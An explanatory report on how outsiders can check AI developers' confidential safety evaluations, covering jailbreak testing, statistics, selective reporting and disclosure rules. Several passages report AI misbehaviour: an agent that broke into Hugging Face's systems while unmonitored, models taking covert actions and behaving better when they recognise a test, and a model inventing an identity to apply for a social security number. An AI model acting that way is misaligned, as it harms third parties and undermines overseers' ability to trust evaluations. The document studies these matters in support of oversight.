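# Verifying AI Safety Progress When Developers Keep Their Evaluation Results Confidential

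## What developers keep private and why outsiders need to check it

The developers of the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, test those models for dangerous abilities, misbehaviour and weak protection against misuse. They publish some results and keep the rest confidential, except for what a few laws now require them to file with governments. Customers, insurers, legislators and the general public therefore learn about a model's safety mainly from the company that sells it. Verification means checking whether a developer's specific claim is true, using evidence that the developer does not control alone. Verifying that safety has improved is harder, because it requires at least two trustworthy results and some assurance that they are comparable.

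Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google released in July 2026, is a typical case. The accompanying document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), claims that the model outperforms its predecessor on content safety. It also claims that the company strengthened protections against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber misuse to make the model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its maker trained it to refuse). The evidence for better content safety is the difference between the two models' scores on automated tests, which was 1.35 percentage points on text prompts and 5.45 points across several languages. The document gives no figure for jailbreak resistance, and it omits starting rates, the number of prompts, the count of failures, sample questions and transcripts. If the score is a rate of policy-breaking answers, as the note "lower is better"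 suggests, a fall of 5.45 points could mean a drop from 6% to about half a percent, or from 40% to about 35%. Google's claim may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it or judge how much the improvement would matter.

### Tests, safeguards and system cards

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what it will do when someone pressures it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is one of the plainer accounts of how evaluations are done. It comes from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests models from several companies, and dates from before February 2025, when the body was still called the AI Safety Institute. The evaluations that require the fewest resources are sets of questions, with a second model grading the answers against a rubric written by experts. Others give the model tools and a task, such as finding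 a "flag" that the testers have hidden in a target computer system.

In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker and look for failures. The institute's experts may take a model through the known steps of a crime, or give it a broad goal such as making a lot of money and see how far it gets. This yields more insight than a question set but costs more, so it covers a narrower range, and the testers usually try each scenario only once. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, lists attack techniques such as long conversations that gradually weaken a model's safeguards, harmful requests in new wording, and edge cases where two of the model's rules conflict. The most serious failure testers can find is a universal jailbreak, a single method of prompting that gets past the model's protections across a whole category of harmful requests.

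Those protections, called safeguards, consist of training the model to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how people and programs use it. Tests with safeguards on and off measure different things, because a model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon may still be able to explain it. The institute therefore asks developers for both the version the public will get and a "helpful only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse.

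Developers report a selection of all this in a system card, a document they publish with a model (Google calls it a "model card"). *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes OpenAI's "Preparedness Framework" as the company's process for tracking and preparing for AI capabilities that could bring new risks of severe harm. The framework is a company risk policy, unlike a preparedness exercise, which is a rehearsal of an emergency to find weaknesses in the response.

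### What stays private, and for what reasons

The material that developers typically hold back is of five kinds:

- Test questions and the rubrics for grading them. Google says on its site for software developers that it strictly manages the datasets for its "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the model team runs at key milestones, and that only high-level insights go back into training.
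- Successful attacks, meaning the exact prompts that beat a safeguard.
- Raw transcripts, including reasoning traces, the text that a model produces while it works towards an answer. These can be the most telling evidence of all. OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), explains that a model which spells out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one which leaves it out.
- Results on unreleased models. OpenAI has held back one such model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.
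- Details of monitoring: which models a monitor covers, what it flags, how often it misses.

An unreleased model can affect people outside the company that develops it. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to a combination of its own models, including one that was still unreleased, all running with reduced refusals for cyber tasks.

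The risk of misuse is the most persuasive reason for secrecy. A working jailbreak for questions about biological weapons is dangerous in itself, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers already withhold details of their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models for this reason. This is a good reason not to publish such material, but it is a weak reason to keep it from a checker who can protect it, and mostly supports rules on handling. The AI Security Institute, for example, restricts such material to named groups and uses code names for companies and tests. In classified fields, the checker may even know more than the developer, since the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers may lack the necessary data or expertise.

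Once test questions are public, they can end up in training data. This is called contamination, and if a model has seen the answers, its score will reflect memory. Contamination is a sound reason to keep questions from the public, but not from a checker who trains no models. If anything, it gives checkers a reason to keep their tests from developers. The AI Security Institute wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, and is reluctant to reveal its full methodology to the companies whose models it examines.

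Trade secrets and security are still reasons to limit what even a trusted checker receives. The Frontier Model Forum holds that assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, and that training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) should be protected. It also warns that detailed documentation of safeguards could help someone exploit them. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI says it sees more groups trying to distill its models, which means training a copy on their outputs. A large archive of transcripts would help such a group. But these are mainly reasons to control copies of sensitive material. A checker can question a model on the developer's premises without holding its weights, and Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors,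 potential acquirers and penetration testers under controlled terms.

Legal exposure is a more awkward reason for secrecy. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general on 80 incidents that in his view showed a "loss of control". A company in that position has an obvious motive to write less down and to show its records to fewer people, including outside checkers, whose notes might end up in court. The public gains nothing from giving in to that motive, but it would be naive to ignore it. Brundage and colleagues want legal safe harbours for auditors who work in good faith, designed to leave no gap in liability.

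Protecting a developer's reputation does not justify keeping evaluation results from anyone. At least one recent agreement reflects this principle. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes terms that let OpenAI ask the outside evaluator Apollo Research to remove confidential information from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons led a developer to withhold a result. A system card looks the same whether the developer left out a transcript because it contains dangerous chemistry or because it is embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings. Someone has to see the transcript to know why it was withheld, and this is a stronger argument for an outside checker than general suspicion of companies.

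### How a result travels from the test to the public

Suppose a developer's red team attacks a new model for two weeks, and the company later announces that its testers found no universal jailbreak. Several conditions must be met before anyone should believe that claim.

The test has to be strong enough to reveal problems. Two weeks of testing may be too short, or the testers too inexperienced, and the Frontier Model Forum admits that even expert teams may miss novel attacks. Tests of dangerous abilities can be weak in less visible ways. A quiz on pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology, and a capture-the-flag exercise may reward skill at puzzles more than skill at breaking into real systems. A test can also be so hard that no model passes it until models are already dangerous.

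The developer then writes its record. Suppose the red team found three prompts that worked on most of the forbidden topics but not all. The developer decides whether any of them counts as "universal", and it could leave all three out of the record without stating anything false. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest here, in which safety teams face pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Records can be wrong even without such pressure, because they describe a safeguard as designed, and the safeguard in operation may differ or be absent. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Even extensive documents about the monitoring system would not have revealed this unless someone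 had also asked which models it covered.

A checker can correct these faults only as far as access allows. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to longer assessments by four outside evaluators, but it may still withhold information from one of them, Apollo Research, on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Some such limits are reasonable, but they mean that a finding of no problems covers only what the evaluators could see.

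Brundage and colleagues accept redaction, the removal of confidential material before publication, provided that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report. But redaction can remove the evidence for a published conclusion, leaving readers to trust the checker instead of the developer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

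The last step is the public summary, which can obscure a result without stating anything false. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, from September 2026, claims "a significant leap" in resistance to prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in material that the model reads), as measured by Gray Swan, an outside testing firm, but does not say how large the leap was. The model's card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), sums up the human red-teaming for content safety as "similar or improved" without giving counts. Wording can also make a loss sound smaller than a gain of about the same size. In July, a gain of 5.45 points on the multilingual safety test was part of the evidence that the new model "outperforms" the old one, but in September, performance that fell 5.4 points on the multilingual test was said to have "regressed slightly".

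In 2025, Fortune reported that an AI governance expert had called Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". It also reported that OpenAI would not publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that the model was not a frontier model.

### True, relevant, improving

There are three separate questions about any published result: whether the reported number is true, whether it measures safety, and whether it has improved over time. Answering one does little to answer the others, but both critics and defenders of developers often confuse them.

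Checking whether a reported result is true requires repeating the test. The Frontier Model Forum calls this replication and recommends it above all for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Replication needs the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model. Even then, small differences in settings can change the outcome, and models do not answer the same way every time. Without this access, outsiders have to take the developer's word for the result. OpenAI recently published its models' results on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, notes that the values come from the company's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them.

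Even if they could, perplexity would still be a measure of capability, and a correct value would not show whether the model is safe. Tests labelled as safety tests can have the same problem. Google DeepMind's staff reviewed the answers that their automated tests had flagged in Gemini 3.6 Flash, and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. That is reassuring about the model but less so about the score. If most of the flagged answers were harmless or minor, a fall of 1.35 points may reflect fewer of those answers and no change in the rate of dangerous ones. A checker examines such problems by reviewing the method, not just rerunning it. Transluce, another of OpenAI's four outside evaluators, plans to do this kind of review. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of planned work on how well OpenAI's internal evaluations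 capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success without doing the task).

A reported result can also be accurate and relevant but inferred from tests of another model. For most of the severe risks, Google DeepMind did not report new results for Gemini 3.6 Flash. It argued that the model had no meaningful new capabilities compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had stayed below the company's critical levels, and it ran additional tests only for cyber. This reasoning may be sound, but outsiders would need to check the comparison between the two models as well as the original tests.

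Improvement over time needs a constant yardstick, and here the Gemini cards are instructive. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* report their safety scores in the same way as the cards for 3.6 and 3.8, as differences from the model before. Together the four cards form a chain, in which a minus sign marks an improvement:

| Comparison (2026) | Text safety, points | Multilingual safety, points |
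|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash against 3 Flash, May | −3.9 | −2.6 |
| 3.6 Flash against 3.5 Flash, July | −1.35 | −5.45 |
| 3.7 Flash against 3.6 Flash, August | +1.17 | −0.48 |
| 3.8 Flash against 3.7 Flash, September | −0.4 | +5.4 |

Adding up the steps from 3.5 to 3.8 gives an improvement of 0.58 points on text and 0.53 across languages, but these totals are meaningless because the tests changed. In both the July and September cards, Google DeepMind warns that it has refined its tests and that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The totals therefore cannot show that three releases left safety nearly unchanged, and the four rows cannot show a trend. An evaluator with both models and one fixed set of prompts could make the comparison directly. The AI Security Institute estimates that automated tests of this sort take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality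 checks and a report.

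## What would show that safety has improved

Running one fixed set of prompts on both models removes the most obvious fault in a comparison, but several others can remain. Suppose a developer reports that attacks succeeded against its old model 6% of the time and against its new one 2% of the time. An outsider can treat the difference as progress only if the two results match in these respects:

- Both concern the same threat, meaning the same harm and the same kind of attacker. A model can get better at refusing a novice's questions about pathogens without becoming any harder for an expert to misuse.
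- Both models took the same test, or two tests with enough shared items to link them.
- The attackers had the same skills, hours, tools and number of tries against each model.
- The same graders applied the same rule for what counts as a success.
- The developer can name the exact version of each model and of its safeguards, and these match what customers received.
- Each result comes with its number of attempts and a range of uncertainty.

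Reusing the same attack prompts may not give attackers the same chance against a new model as against the old one. A developer that has seen which attacks beat its old model will usually train the new one to refuse them, so a rerun will show a large gain even if a fresh attacker would get through just as quickly. In 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten government AI institutes, addressed a related problem in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Its rule is that scoring should stay the same in every comparison, while prompts and settings may vary with the purpose, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do. The equivalent for safeguards is to hold the attackers' effort constant and let them choose their own prompts. A careful developer would report that result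 alongside the rerun.

### Twelve successes against four

Say that the 6% and the 2% come from 200 attempts on each model, with 12 successes against the old one and 4 against the new. The difference is 4 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in that difference, is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 200) ≈ 0.0195, or 1.95 points.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives 4 ± 3.8, or 0.2 to 7.8 points. The new model is probably more robust against these attacks, but the gain could be tiny. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives slightly weaker evidence of improvement. If the two models were equally robust, a gap at least this wide would appear about 7% of the time.

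*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's federal innovation department, ISED, gives a similar example from the country's AI safety institute. A score of 83 out of 100 has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. But comparing two intervals by eye is only a rough method. For the 12 and 4 successes, the separate intervals overlap (3.5% to 10.2% for the old model, 0.8% to 5.0% for the new one), yet the interval for the difference just excludes zero. Developers should publish the interval for the difference.

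This arithmetic is valid only if the 200 attempts are independent, which is rare in red-teaming. If the testers tried ten variations on each of 20 ideas, variations on the same idea would tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the standard error grows by about two-thirds. The interval then runs from −2.4 to 10.4 points, so the new model might be less safe than the old one.

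More detail can also strengthen the developer's case. If both models faced the same 200 attacks, the strength of the evidence depends on how many attacks had a different outcome on the new model. If the four that beat the new model had also beaten the old one, then eight attacks stopped working and none started, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If the old model had instead resisted all four, the published totals would be the same, but twelve attacks would have stopped working and four would have started, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

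Suppose that testers spent 100 hours on the old model but only 20 on the new one because the launch was close. They found roughly one success every eight hours on the old model and one every five hours on the new, which suggests that the new model is easier to break. But these rates are not conclusive, since attackers learn as they go and nobody knows what another 80 hours on the new model would have turned up. Unequal effort can still allow a useful comparison. If the testers had spent more time on the new model and still found fewer successes, it would be fairly clear that the new model was harder to break, though not by how much. Some testers use time itself as the measure, as the AI Security Institute does when it tracks how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak.

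Changing the test can also make the comparison invalid. Suppose the developer replaced 50 of the 200 prompts because they had leaked onto the web, and those 50 had produced 8 of the 12 successes against the old model. The old model then failed four times on the 150 prompts that both tests share. If the new model's four failures were all on those 150 prompts, it did no better than the old model on them. The developer can fix this by running the old model on the new prompts, if it has kept that model and its safeguards in working order.

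Finally, the true success rate of attacks can be above zero even when every attempt in a test fails. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n. For 200 attempts the bound is 1.5%, and at that rate an attacker who can try 100 times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

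The bound is much weaker for the claim that testers found no universal jailbreak, because n is then the number of independent searches, however many prompts each search involved. If one team searches once, n is 1, the approximation no longer works, and the exact upper bound is 95%, which rules out almost nothing.

### Choosing which result to publish

These calculations also assume that the developer reports every result. Suppose that the true success rate of attacks against a model is 6%, and that the developer runs the 200-attempt test ten times. On average, the lowest of the ten counts will be about 7 successes, or 3.6%. A developer that publishes only that run will seem to have cut the rate by 40% without changing the model. For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected best of N results is above the average by 0.56 standard deviations when N is 2, 1.54 when N is 10 and 1.87 when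 N is 20, so hiding even a few runs can make the published score look much better. Testing ten slightly different versions of a model and publishing only the best result has a similar effect, except that part of the gain may be real.

There is good evidence that developers have had this opportunity, though in a ranking of chatbots by popularity rather than safety. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous answers and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. They combined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models, and sampled the site between January and March 2025 for models that companies were testing under private names. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. The site let companies keep these models' scores private.

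Singh and colleagues couldn't see those scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. To estimate the effect, they entered their own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine in between. The margins of error were around 20 points, so chance can explain the gap between the identical copies, and a company free to discard the lower score would have passed four competitors by luck. The simulations are weaker evidence because the paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Many of the authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, but that is not a strong reason to dismiss the experiment with identical copies.

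Confidential safety tests are more exposed to this problem than a public website, where outsiders could at least count the private entries. Singh and colleagues favour permanently publishing every score, but that would defeat the purpose of confidentiality. A developer could instead publish how many times it ran a test and let an outside evaluator inspect the logs. It could also preregister the test, which the Network describes as documenting and approving the experiments and a draft report before anyone starts work on the model. Technical proof that a stated test took place would not be enough, because it would not show how many other tests the developer ran.

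Selection can also happen without anyone intending to mislead. Evaluators often adjust their prompts until a model performs well. If they then report the model's score on the same questions, it will be too high. The Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities, and suggests reserving 20–30% of the questions for the final result.

### Gains in capability that look like gains in safety

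A difference can pass all these checks and still have little to do with safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how far scores on safety benchmarks follow a model's general ability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, such as mathematics and medical questions, into one capability score per model. This score was the first principal component, the weighted sum of test results on which the models differ most, and it captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

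| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resists more attacks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's opinion less often | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Knows less that is useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

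For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. A developer could therefore expect to raise its ETHICS score just by training a bigger model. The negative figures mean that more capable models did worse on jailbreak tests, so a better score on one is unlikely to be a by-product of scale.

A model with fewer misconceptions is better in that respect, whatever the cause. But when the cause is greater general ability, the developer can't credit the gain to safety work or infer that overall risk has fallen, because the same growth in ability brings more knowledge of weapons. The correlations between safety benchmarks and capability date from 2024 and come from models far weaker than today's. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark be published with its correlation with capability, and that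 developers reassess old benchmarks as training methods change.

Later work has shown that a lack of ability can also look like safety. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports on tests that the network's institutes ran on AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. On tasks that could leak sensitive information, one model behaved safely 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian evaluators found that in Farsi the model was worse at using the tools it needed to do harm, not more careful. They expect it to become less safe as its Farsi improves. A fall in harmful outcomes is therefore good evidence of safety only if evaluators also record why each attempt failed. The French institute tried this in a variation of the test by asking the grader whether the model's tool calls had worked.

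### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment in which they trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of such actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. They could not rule out that it explained part of the fall.

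Suppose that an old model and a new one never misbehave when they recognise a test, and that each misbehaves in 10% of all other cases. If the old model recognises 10% of tests and the new one 60%, their measured rates of misbehaviour will be 9% and 4%. The measured rate falls by more than half, although the two models behave identically whenever they think the situation is real.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it would be in use, because the model may do harm when it believes nothing is at stake. In the tests on agents, Seah and colleagues describe a model that invented an identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, then remarked on how important it was to use "such simulations responsibly". Among the English tasks, they noticed at least two cases of this kind of awareness in one model and five in the other. Evaluators therefore can't correct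 for awareness by marking every result down.

The Network advises reporting any awareness of being tested that a model expresses and discussing how it may have affected the result. It warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring unspoken awareness is still a research problem. A comparison between two models would need to report at least the rate of expressed awareness in both, since a fall in misbehaviour that coincides with a jump in awareness is weak evidence that safety has improved.

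### How scoring and testers change a result

The way failures are counted can reverse a result, even when everyone agrees on what happened in each attempt. Suppose the 200 attempts on each model consisted of ten tries on each of 20 forbidden topics. The old model's 12 failures might all concern two topics, and the new model's 4 failures might concern four. The attackers' success rate would then have fallen from 6% to 2% of attempts, while the share of topics on which an attacker got through at least once would have risen from 10% to 20%. Counting by topic is arguably better for safeguards, since an attacker who needs one answer can keep trying.

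Such differences can easily arise in real tests. In the hacking puzzles in the agent exercise, two models each tried every task ten times. On one set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 39. Counting the tasks a model usually solves would make these models look much less dangerous than counting the tasks it has ever solved. The choice of formula matters too. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) on the same benchmark, and found that one had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other 20.1%.

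Results also depend on the grader, and the network's institutes have compared model graders with human ones. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested two models in ten languages. In six of the languages, the model grader disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers, and in Japanese it disagreed on 18.9%. Most often, they disagreed because the model grader passed an answer that began with a warning and then supplied the harmful content. In tests of agents, Seah and colleagues found that model and human graders disagreed on 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. The model graders were usually more lenient than the human ones, but they were stricter in Mandarin.

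The human graders are an imperfect standard too. They sometimes disagreed with each other about the same agent, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. Still, the comparison shows that a gain of 4 points may mean little if the developer changed its grader between releases. Even with the same grader, a new model might score as safer just because it opens more of its harmful answers with a warning.

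In the network's first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. Singapore measured a score of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer and how much text they let the model write. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score was 96.2%. On a reading test, the institutes deliberately used different prompts, and the scores ranged from 73.3% in the UK to 82.7% in the US.

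The British and American margins of error on that reading test were 0.4 and 0.3 points. They accurately measured chance variation within one setup, but didn't cover the choice of setup, which moved the score by more than nine points. On the mathematics test, three government institutes needed each other's code and transcripts to find the fault, even though they wanted to agree and were working with an openly available model. Someone who had received only the three scores could not have found it, so a similar fault could go unnoticed when results are confidential.

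The network published the results of its third exercise in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They suggest that some settings matter less than one might fear. In the hacking tests, Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools. Doubling the amount of text the models could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, produced almost no additional successes. Higher temperature, which makes answers more random, worsened the performance of one of the two models. The statistical analysis and the list of key findings disagree about which one, and readers can notice this only because the detailed results are public.

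Faults in the tests were more serious. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or timeouts, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In a test of dangerous abilities, errors like these make a model look safer than it is, and a developer has little incentive to look for them when the result is reassuring.

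### What a report should state and may withhold

Government institutes have begun to write down what evaluators should disclose. ISED's guidance makes openness the default and requires at least five disclosures: the purpose of the test and the situations it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. The Network wants evaluators to record the model version, the company hosting the model, the test code version and every relevant setting. It also recommends that they document whether safeguards were on or off and why, record any attempts to get around them, and keep complete logs of the model's and the grader's work. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a separate summary of the members' discussions that the UK AI Security Institute published in February 2026, adds that evaluators should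 describe each test separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

The Canadian guidance lets evaluators withhold dangerous datasets, details of successful attacks and test questions at risk of contamination, but it asks them to describe what they hold back as fully as is safe. Evaluators who can't publish a dataset on chemical weapons, for example, should explain how they built and validated it, and perhaps supply harmless artificial examples. They can still share attack methods with government institutes under secure conditions, and with developers, who may need the full details to fix the weakness.

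None of these exceptions covers the number of attempts or successes, the hours attackers spent, the version of the safeguards or the interval for the difference. A developer could meet most of the conditions for a fair comparison without revealing any prompts. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.6 Flash omits the number of prompts, which would help readers judge the result and be of almost no use to an attacker.

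These documents are recommendations, however, and the Network's guidance covers only automated tests of what models can do. It excludes red-teaming of safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and most of what is particular to agents, so it doesn't directly apply to a claim that attacks now succeed 2% of the time instead of 6%. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to focus on agents next. In February 2026, their list of open questions still included how much evaluators should disclose about dangerous capabilities.

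## What developers publish and what they must file with governments

No developer has to follow that guidance. What outsiders learn depends on what each company chooses to publish and, increasingly, on laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. It matters who can read the results under those laws, because results that only officials see are of little direct use to customers or journalists.

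### What companies publish by choice

System cards are the most detailed documents that developers regularly publish. But developers write each one for a launch and can change the tests between cards, as Google DeepMind did with its Gemini cards. Some developers also publish risk reports, which use test results to argue how dangerous a model is overall. In October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, along with a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Readers can therefore see which parts of Anthropic's argument METR accepted.

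Incident disclosures can reveal failures that neither kind of document covers. OpenAI admitted only after the attack on Hugging Face that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. But the number of disclosures is a bad measure of safety, because a company that looks harder for incidents will find more.

The Hiroshima reporting framework is more uniform. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs it for the G7 and publishes developers' answers to a common questionnaire online. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's procedures at length in its answers on evaluation but includes no test results there. It mentions that more than 100 outside red-teamers, speaking 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o before its launch, but not what they found. Asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, OpenAI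 answered only "yes". The OECD has since announced a pilot of a second version of the framework. Unless the OECD asks for results in the new questionnaire, successive yearly reports will mostly show how companies' descriptions of themselves have changed.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure how much AI developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports an average score of 40.69 for 13 companies, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The average therefore appears to have lost most of its 2024 gain within a year.

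These scores are a poor measure of change over time, for the same reasons that many comparisons of safety tests are poor. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 they had also started asking companies to submit reports, instead of relying on information that was already public. Companies responded by disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which explains much of that year's jump in scores. The gain in transparency was real, but it came from the researchers asking. In 2025 several companies did not submit a report, and the researchers had to search for the information themselves. One of these companies was Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points.

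Some of the decline is probably still genuine. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and a change of indicators can't explain that. The drops of 2 points for Amazon, 5 for Anthropic and 6 for Google could easily be artefacts of the change. Meta's drop, from 60 to 31 according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, is harder to explain that way.

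A bigger problem for anyone interested in safety is that most of the index covers other topics. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the scoring sheet for the company's o3 and o4-mini models, awards one point out of 29 for data and computing power. OpenAI earned it by naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. The information it didn't disclose for the other 28 points matters to copyright holders and climate researchers but has little bearing on whether a jailbreak test was fair. A company could gain 20 points on the index without publishing any more safety results.

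Wan and colleagues find that companies publish many evaluation results but seldom describe their methods in enough detail for anyone to reproduce them. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests, so outsiders can't rule out contamination. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all score near the middle. The researchers suspect that large developers want to avoid the bottom of the table and have no incentive to reach the top. They also don't expect market forces to fix many of the gaps.

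### The EU's file and its public summary

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, including with adversarial attacks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission. A voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign the Code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

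Under the safety chapter, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office its general safety framework and, normally by the time a model goes on sale, a "Model Report". The report must explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, describe the evaluations behind that judgement, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The developer may redact the office's copy only where national security law requires it. Officials can therefore read what the model wrote and judge for themselves whether the test measured anything dangerous. But five samples are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and the developer draws them.

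The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only to the extent necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential material in the files they receive.

OpenAI, for example, publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as both its public summary under the Code and the framework that California requires. The document sorts cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks into three tiers of capability, with examples of each. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation because OpenAI considers its approach to that risk exploratory, and the company warns that most of the loss-of-control tiers may change substantially. Outsiders can't track progress against thresholds that don't exist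 yet or may soon change. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently, so readers have two scales to reconcile.

The Code calls for independent outside evaluators with "appropriate" access, time and information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that it doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice. They note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer may go without outside evaluators if it searched properly and found nobody qualified, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

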